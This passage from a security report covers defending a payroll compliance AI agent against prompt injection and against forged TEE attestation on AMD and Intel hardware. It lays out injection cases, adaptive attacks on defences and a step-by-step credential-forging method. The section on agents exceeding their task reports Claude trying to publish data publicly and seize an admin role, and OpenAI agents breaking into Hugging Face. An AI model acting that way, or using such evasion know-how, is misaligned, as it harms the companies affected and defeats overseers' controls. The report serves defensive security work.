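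In their prototype, running the filters and generating responses each took 25–38% longer than without a TEE, and producing the proof added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much to rent, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mostly because the protected program needed more memory. The prototype also relies on Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly, so it does not protect against a hostile cloud operator.

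### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Reddy and Gujral suggest marking text from outside the company and telling the model not to follow commands in it. This is easy to do, but it works only if the model obeys that instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of twelve published defences that try to detect or resist injected text. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and more than 95% of the time against one that marks untrusted text.

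A stronger approach keeps untrusted text away from the LLM that decides what to do. In a system called CaMeL, a planning LLM turns the user's request into a short program before it receives any outside data. A second LLM, which cannot call tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns values to the program. For the March review, the program might fetch three invoices, extract their amounts, compare them with the payments and report any differences. The hidden instruction could make the second LLM return a false amount, but it could not add a step that sends an email.

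Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which raises the cost of running the model.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) identifies another drawback. Because the planner writes its program before any tool replies, somebody has to document the format of every tool's reply in advance. This is a modest, one-time job for a fixed set of tools. Tasks that depend on what a document contains are a harder problem for the compliance agent. If an invoice refers to a credit note, a program that did not allow for one cannot simply fetch it.

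### Limiting where data can go

*SPA* (2026) divides information-flow rules into confidentiality rules, which determine where sensitive data may go, and integrity rules, which determine which actions untrusted data may influence. The contractor's attack breaks both, because an untrusted invoice triggers an email that lists other people's payments.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, enforce both with a label (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may receive the data and *t* is its level of trust. When an agent reads data with two different labels, APPA combines them by keeping only the recipients they share and the lower level of trust:

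(*R*₁, *t*₁) ∧ (*R*₂, *t*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂))

| What the agent has read | Permitted recipients | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The department's payments | Officer, auditor | Trusted |
| The contractor's invoice | Officer, auditor, contractor | Suspicious |
| Both | Officer, auditor | Suspicious |

The agent can no longer email the contractor, because the contractor isn't allowed to see everything the agent has read. The label covers the agent's whole session, so rewording or encoding the payments doesn't help the attacker.

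Like the earlier rule that stops email after a database read, this one also blocks harmless emails. Since labels can only become stricter, an agent that reads one suspicious document can no longer take any action that requires trusted information. APPA offers several ways around this. A person or program with the right authority can approve one exact call, or approved software can remove the sensitive data first. The agent can also create a temporary copy of itself to read the suspicious document and return only values in a fixed format, though those values could still be false.

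In their tests, no attack succeeded in any of the 1,320 episodes with APPA enabled. Utility, a measure of how much legitimate work the agent completed, ranged from 64.2% to 91%. Utility at the low end of that range would be a serious problem for a payroll department. Kravchenko works for the vendor Archestra. The results apply only to the policies tested.

The labels must also be correct. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, an earlier system of this kind, treats unlabelled data as trusted. APPA treats it as unknown and blocks a call that depends on the missing label unless approved software can determine what the label should be. This is safer but blocks more work.

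Most tests of these systems use attacks written before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, with an attack designed to get around it. Progent cut the average success rate of attacks on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the tailored attack did no better, at 2.6%. This is encouraging, but they tried only one template for the tailored attack on one weak model, and they did not test attacks that use a model's internals to find effective wording.

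### Asking a person to approve

The last rule in the opening table would hold the email until the officer approved it, but an approval prompt might show her only an approved tool, an approved contractor and a harmless file name. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied cases like this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but an injected instruction leads the agent to build the attachment from raw invoice rows. The final request looks normal unless the reviewer knows where the attachment came from.

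They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, and gave four groups different amounts of information:

| What reviewers could see | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
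| The details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the likely result linked to the events behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two rows runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best design, reviewers approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests. At the median review time for that design, an officer with 50 requests a day would spend about 28 minutes on them, compared with 14 minutes using the short descriptions.

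People who review many requests may do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary approval prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. But real users also approve 97% of its prompts.

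Some users avoid approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. The company should therefore require approval only for a few serious actions, such as sending payment data outside the company, and use fixed rules for the rest.

### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An agent can also take harmful actions without an injected instruction. Anthropic describes actions by its Claude model that its classifier blocked inside the company. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another case, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to obtain a role with full administrative control.

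OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent can therefore go far beyond its task without an outside hijacker.

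Keeping untrusted text away from the planner doesn't help in these cases, because the plan itself includes actions the agent shouldn't take. Suppose the compliance agent can't match a payment to an invoice and decides to resolve this by sending the contractor the whole payment list. A rule that an email may include only the recipient's own payment would block both this email and the one the contractor tried to cause, because the rule depends on what the email contains, not why the agent wrote it.

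## Hardware attacks and forged attestation

A hijacked agent is still the company's own program on a genuine protected machine. An attacker who can forge attestation evidence can instead run his own program on an ordinary server, and the company's systems will treat it as the agent.

### What a forged report obtains

Suppose an attacker has extracted the private key that one processor uses to sign attestation reports, and the company's verifier accepts any genuine processor of that type. He can now get the compliance agent's database credential:

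1. His program generates a key pair and asks the credential issuer for the agent's credential. The issuer replies with a nonce.
2. He writes the attestation report himself. It contains the nonce, a hash of his own public key, the agent's expected measurement and a current firmware version. He signs it with the stolen key.
3. The verifier finds a valid signature and acceptable values, so it approves the report.
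4. The issuer signs a 15-minute credential that works only with his key.
5. The payment database runs its usual checks, and they all pass because the credential is genuine.

The fields that normally block attacks don't help against a forged attestation report, because the attacker fills them in. Anyone with the agent's image can calculate the expected measurement. The key hash, which normally prevents relay attacks, now ties the credential to the attacker's key.

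One leaked page of the agent's memory does much less harm than a stolen attestation key. The page might contain a few payments, or a database credential that expires within 15 minutes and is useless without its private key. An attacker with the attestation key can get a new credential each time the old one expires. The earlier formulas for how long an untrusted agent keeps access don't apply to this attack, because they hold only if the agent fails its next appraisal.

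An attacker who can forge attestation reports can ask the key broker for long-lived secrets, such as the key to the agent's saved notes or the model's decryption key. The attacker can also collect data from people who think they are using the agent. If a payroll officer's computer checks attestation before uploading records, a forged report is enough to make it upload them to the attacker's server.

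### Attacks on the memory bus

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that extracting such a key can be cheap. They built a device that sits between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and records the data passing between them. The second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a similar setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

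The recorded data is encrypted, but current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues used these repetitions to recover a key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys. The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so an attestation check would have found no missing patches. With this key, they could sign SGX and TDX reports on any computer.

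The researchers then tested the forgery on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. They presented GPU evidence from a different computer as their own, which let a front end for a language model pass NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. A company using such a service would be sending its payroll prompts to a server without that protection.

The results for AMD are narrower. On a Zen 5 processor, the current generation in these tests, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an encryption library running inside a confidential VM. An attacker could steal the compliance agent's private key this way, but could not use it to sign attestation reports.

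Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, also work on the memory bus. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes Battering RAM as a low-cost device for older DDR4 memory. It makes two addresses point to the same memory location while the machine is running, which evades checks made at startup. WireTap, by several of the TEE.fail researchers, broke SGX on servers by recording memory traffic. TEE.fail extended that approach to newer DDR5 memory.

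### Physical attacks and the makers' threat model

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. Asad and colleagues defend this exclusion and think the attacks confirm it, because SEV-SNP's design already assumes that whoever hosts the hardware won't tamper with it.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for the memory of the company's own agent, because a data centre can control who reaches its servers. It is much less reasonable for attestation keys, because an attacker can buy a server and extract its key at home, where the data centre's security offers no protection. The attack then depends on whether the company's verifier accepts evidence from that server.

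AMD has started to address some physical attacks. Its firmware now checks at startup for different memory addresses that point to the same physical location, and the attestation report shows whether the check finished. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the AMD Secure Processor. AMD says this attack is outside its threat model but released fixes for EPYC server processors from the 7003 to the 9005 series.

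### How AMD ties keys to firmware versions

AMD's earlier SEV kept the same signing key through every firmware update. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and forge attestation reports with the latest version number.

SEV-SNP gives each firmware version a different key. Every chip has its own secret root seed, stored in fuses, and the chip hashes this seed repeatedly. Version numbers run from 0 to 255:

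seed(*v*) = the root seed hashed 255 − *v* times

For versions 8 and 10, this gives:

seed(10) = the root seed hashed 245 times

seed(8) = the root seed hashed 247 times = hash(hash(seed(10)))

Anyone with the seed for version 10 can therefore hash it twice to get the seed for version 8. AMD designed it this way so that a machine can still attest as an older version. An attacker who extracts the seed for version 8 would have to reverse the hash twice to get the seed for version 10, which is not feasible. The attacker can forge reports only for version 8 or earlier, and a verifier that requires version 10 rejects them.

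Someone who has the root seed can calculate the seeds for both versions and hash it 244 times to get the seed for version 11, even before AMD releases that version.

This is a slight simplification. On the processors that Shen and Qin studied, the chip goes through this process three times, once each for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, which all have their own version numbers. It derives the signing key, called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, from the final result. Some cloud companies use their own signing key instead, but the chip receives that key protected by the versioned one, so it is no safer.

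### The attack on AMD EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin used a software-only attack to extract the root seed from processors in the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), the first to support SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the host and be able to replace its boot firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an operator who can do both.

Shen and Qin's attack combines two weaknesses. The first stage, which they call MilanLaunchy, uses old firmware with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, and lets the attacker run code on the Secure Processor. AMD had responded to the flaw by raising the firmware's version number, so this stage yields only the seed for the lowest version. The second stage, BadFuse, recovers the root seed. The chip stops software from reading the fuses that store the root seed but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this.

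AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, published on 12 May 2026, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that is "not possible on modern firmware". It doesn't mention BadFuse. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April, AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

Shen and Qin print this reply without answering it directly, but their analysis contradicts it. The attacker chooses which firmware the machine starts, and Milan doesn't stop him from reinstalling the old bootloader. The flawed startup code is permanently in the chip. They agree that the 2021 fix works against MilanLaunchy on its own, because old firmware gives the attacker only an old seed, but BadFuse removes that restriction. Their argument is stronger because the verifier receives a report that lists modern firmware whatever the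 machine is running.

The researchers demonstrated the whole attack only on Milan. Firmware for the two later generations, Zen 4 and Zen 5, has an extra check that blocks MilanLaunchy. But BadFuse needs only a way to run code on the Secure Processor, and AMD's August notice describes a possible way to do that on unpatched newer processors. It is not known whether the newer processors' fuses have the same weakness.

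### Software attacks that don't steal the key

An attacker can also get a genuine signature on false evidence. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on the Reverse Map Table, which normally keeps the hypervisor from changing a confidential VM's memory. The Secure Processor fills in this table when the host enables SEV-SNP. The attack misconfigures the connections inside the chip so that those entries don't reach memory, which leaves the table under the hypervisor's control.

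They used this to replace the stored measurement of a modified VM with that of the original, and the Secure Processor signed the false value every time. They also used it to switch on a debugging mode after the VM had passed attestation, which let the hypervisor read and change the VM's memory. That took 1.59 milliseconds on average.

The rogue administrator could therefore start an altered compliance agent on the company's rented server and get the real agent's credentials for the altered one. Unlike someone with a stolen key, he can do this only on a machine he controls, and he cannot use Fabricked to change the firmware version in the report.

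In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) got the same two results by tricking the Secure Processor into changing the settings of other parts of the chip. The attack took 1 to 25 milliseconds and required no prior knowledge of the VM. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* attributes this class of attack to connections that were designed for speed and fall short of security requirements.

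StackWarp attacks the running VM instead. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), modern processors can run two programs on one core at the same time. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, used code on one half of a core to shift the stack pointer of a VM on the other half. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its temporary data and return addresses. The researchers recovered an encryption key, bypassed a login password, and gained administrator rights inside the VM. The last attack succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, each within 8 seconds.

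StackWarp does not forge reports, but an attacker who gets administrator rights in the agent's VM may not need to forge one. The attacker can request a genuine report that covers their own public key, and the launch measurement will still match.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Effect on attestation | Affected AMD processors | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | Host software and firmware | Forged reports for any version | EPYC 7003 | No fix that a verifier can rely on |
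| Fabricked | Host software and firmware | False measurement with a genuine signature | Tested on Zen 5; AMD lists fixes for EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Firmware released in November and December 2025 |
| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor | False measurement with a genuine signature | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | AMD acknowledged the flaw and assigned two CVE numbers |
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with SMT on | No direct effect | Underlying flaw found on Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Microcode updates, or turning SMT off |

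Zhang and colleagues have less direct evidence for StackWarp on Zen 5 servers than their summary suggests. They describe attacks on SEV-SNP on Zen 5, but the Zen 5 chip they list as tested is a desktop model, and they mark the SEV attack as not applicable to it.

A company that prioritizes patches by severity score may patch these flaws too late. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives StackWarp 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives Fabricked 5.9. The scores for both flaws include no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers recovered a private key with StackWarp and read a VM's memory with Fabricked.

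### Side channels that reveal prompts and outputs

An attacker may also be able to infer what the agent is doing without reading its memory directly. Asad and colleagues list shared caches, branch prediction and operation timing among the channels that SEV-SNP does not fully close.

Repeated ciphertext can also leak information. Suppose an agent writes its verdict on each of 40 payments, either "cleared" or "suspicious", to the same block of memory. Someone who can observe the encrypted block sees two repeating patterns, and if he knows the verdict on one payment, he can work out the other 39. Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that use repeated ciphertext to recover a neural network's weights and its users' inputs. It is a separate question how much of a long prompt to a language model such an attack could recover.

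Newer AMD processors offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but does not stop a device on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues used such a device to extract a signing key on Zen 5. Where the feature is unavailable or turned off, programmers can add a fresh random value to sensitive blocks so that the ciphertext doesn't repeat.

Memory access patterns can also reveal a prompt. Suppose a model running on a CPU stores 8 KB of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and reads the matching entry whenever a token appears in the prompt. Each entry fills two 4 KB pages, so a hypervisor that can tell which pages the VM uses could identify the tokens one by one. This is an illustration, not a measured attack, but it matters to a company that chooses a CPU to save money. Its software could avoid the leak by reading entries in a pattern that doesn't depend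 on the prompt, though this would be slower.

Outputs can leak over the network even when encrypted, because encryption hides the text of an answer but usually not its length. If the agent sends each token as soon as the model produces it, an observer can record the size and timing of every token. The compliance agent's answers are mostly short tool calls, so it can wait for the whole answer and pad it to a fixed size without much delay.

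### Dependence on the chip makers

Asad and colleagues observe that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with trust in one. The company relies on AMD for the processor's design, its firmware, its signing keys and the certificates that authenticate those keys.

AMD and Intel cannot repair every flaw in chips they have already sold. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. AMD cannot rewrite the startup code in its Milan processors. The chipmaker also decides which vulnerability reports deserve a response, and a company that relies on the chips has no say if it disagrees, as with BadFuse.

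How well outside researchers can examine a chip's security depends on what its maker publishes. Schlüter and colleagues could study AMD's design partly because AMD has released some of its firmware source code. They gave up on a similar analysis of Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a published attack on Intel like Fabricked is therefore weak evidence that Intel's design is safer.

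### Which remedies survive a forged report

The verifier can guard against a forger who has a Milan root seed by rejecting every Milan processor. The forger can't get around this by claiming to use a newer chip, because AMD's certificate identifies the chip and he can't alter it. However, the company loses access to cheaper, older servers. The same policy would not be practical against TEE.fail, which Chuang and colleagues say affects nearly all commercially available server TEEs.

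Requiring a minimum firmware version works when the attacker can't forge the version number. AMD's notice on Fabricked calls for SEV firmware version 5 or later on the EPYC 9005 series, and 28 or later on the 8004 and 9004 series. The 7003 series (Milan) needs version 29 and a separate flag in the attestation report. But someone with a Milan root seed can hash it 226 times to get the seed for version 29, and can also set the flag. A minimum version also fails against TEE.fail, because the attestation key came from a fully updated machine.

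**Lists of known machines.** The verifier can keep a list of known chips and accept evidence only from those. A key extracted from a server in the attacker's home is then useless, because AMD's or Intel's certificate shows that it belongs to a chip that isn't on the list. The list doesn't help if the attacker extracts the key from a listed server. On AMD's Milan chips, a rogue cloud administrator may be able to do that without touching the machine. The company also has to update the list whenever the cloud operator moves the agent to new hardware.

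The data centre can provide evidence of physical custody by signing a statement that a particular chip is on its premises. An attacker who forges the processor's report would still lack this statement, which is signed with a different key. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. The endorsement in TEE Anchor, described earlier, serves a similar purpose. This remedy again requires some trust in the operator, so it protects against outsiders but not the operator. The operator also needs to withdraw the statement when it retires a server, or someone could buy the server second-hand and use its key.

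**Narrow credentials** limit the damage even when a forger passes every attestation check, because the database enforces their limits separately. If the issuer gives out credentials only for tasks that an officer has opened, the forger can read one department's March payments but not the whole database. A short lifetime adds little, since the forger can renew the credential. Narrow permissions also can't protect a secret that a single release exposes in full, such as the model's decryption key.

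**Detecting an identity in two places.** The issuer can allow each running agent one active public key and raise an alarm if a second key appears for the same task. This catches a forger who is active while the real agent is running. The cloud operator can avoid the alarm by stopping the real agent first, which looks like an ordinary restart. The issuer could therefore accept a new key only after the company's own deployment system confirms the restart.

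The table compares three cases: a key from a machine the attacker owns, a root seed from the company's rented Milan server, and a false measurement on a rented server with unpatched firmware.

| Remedy | Key from the attacker's own machine | Root seed from the rented server | False measurement on the rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse affected processors | Works, but excludes most server TEEs | Works | Works, but a patch is cheaper |
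| Minimum firmware version | Fails | Fails | Works once a patch exists |
| List of known machines | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Evidence of custody | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Narrow credentials | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss |
| Detect two active keys | Works while the real agent is running | Fails if the operator stops the real agent | Fails if the operator stops the real agent |

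If the company discovers a forgery, it should block the chip before revoking any credentials, because otherwise the attacker can immediately get new ones. It then has to encrypt the agent's saved notes with a new key. A Milan chip must stay blocked permanently, since no firmware update changes its root seed. The model provider has no equivalent remedy if the attacker has already decrypted and copied the weights.
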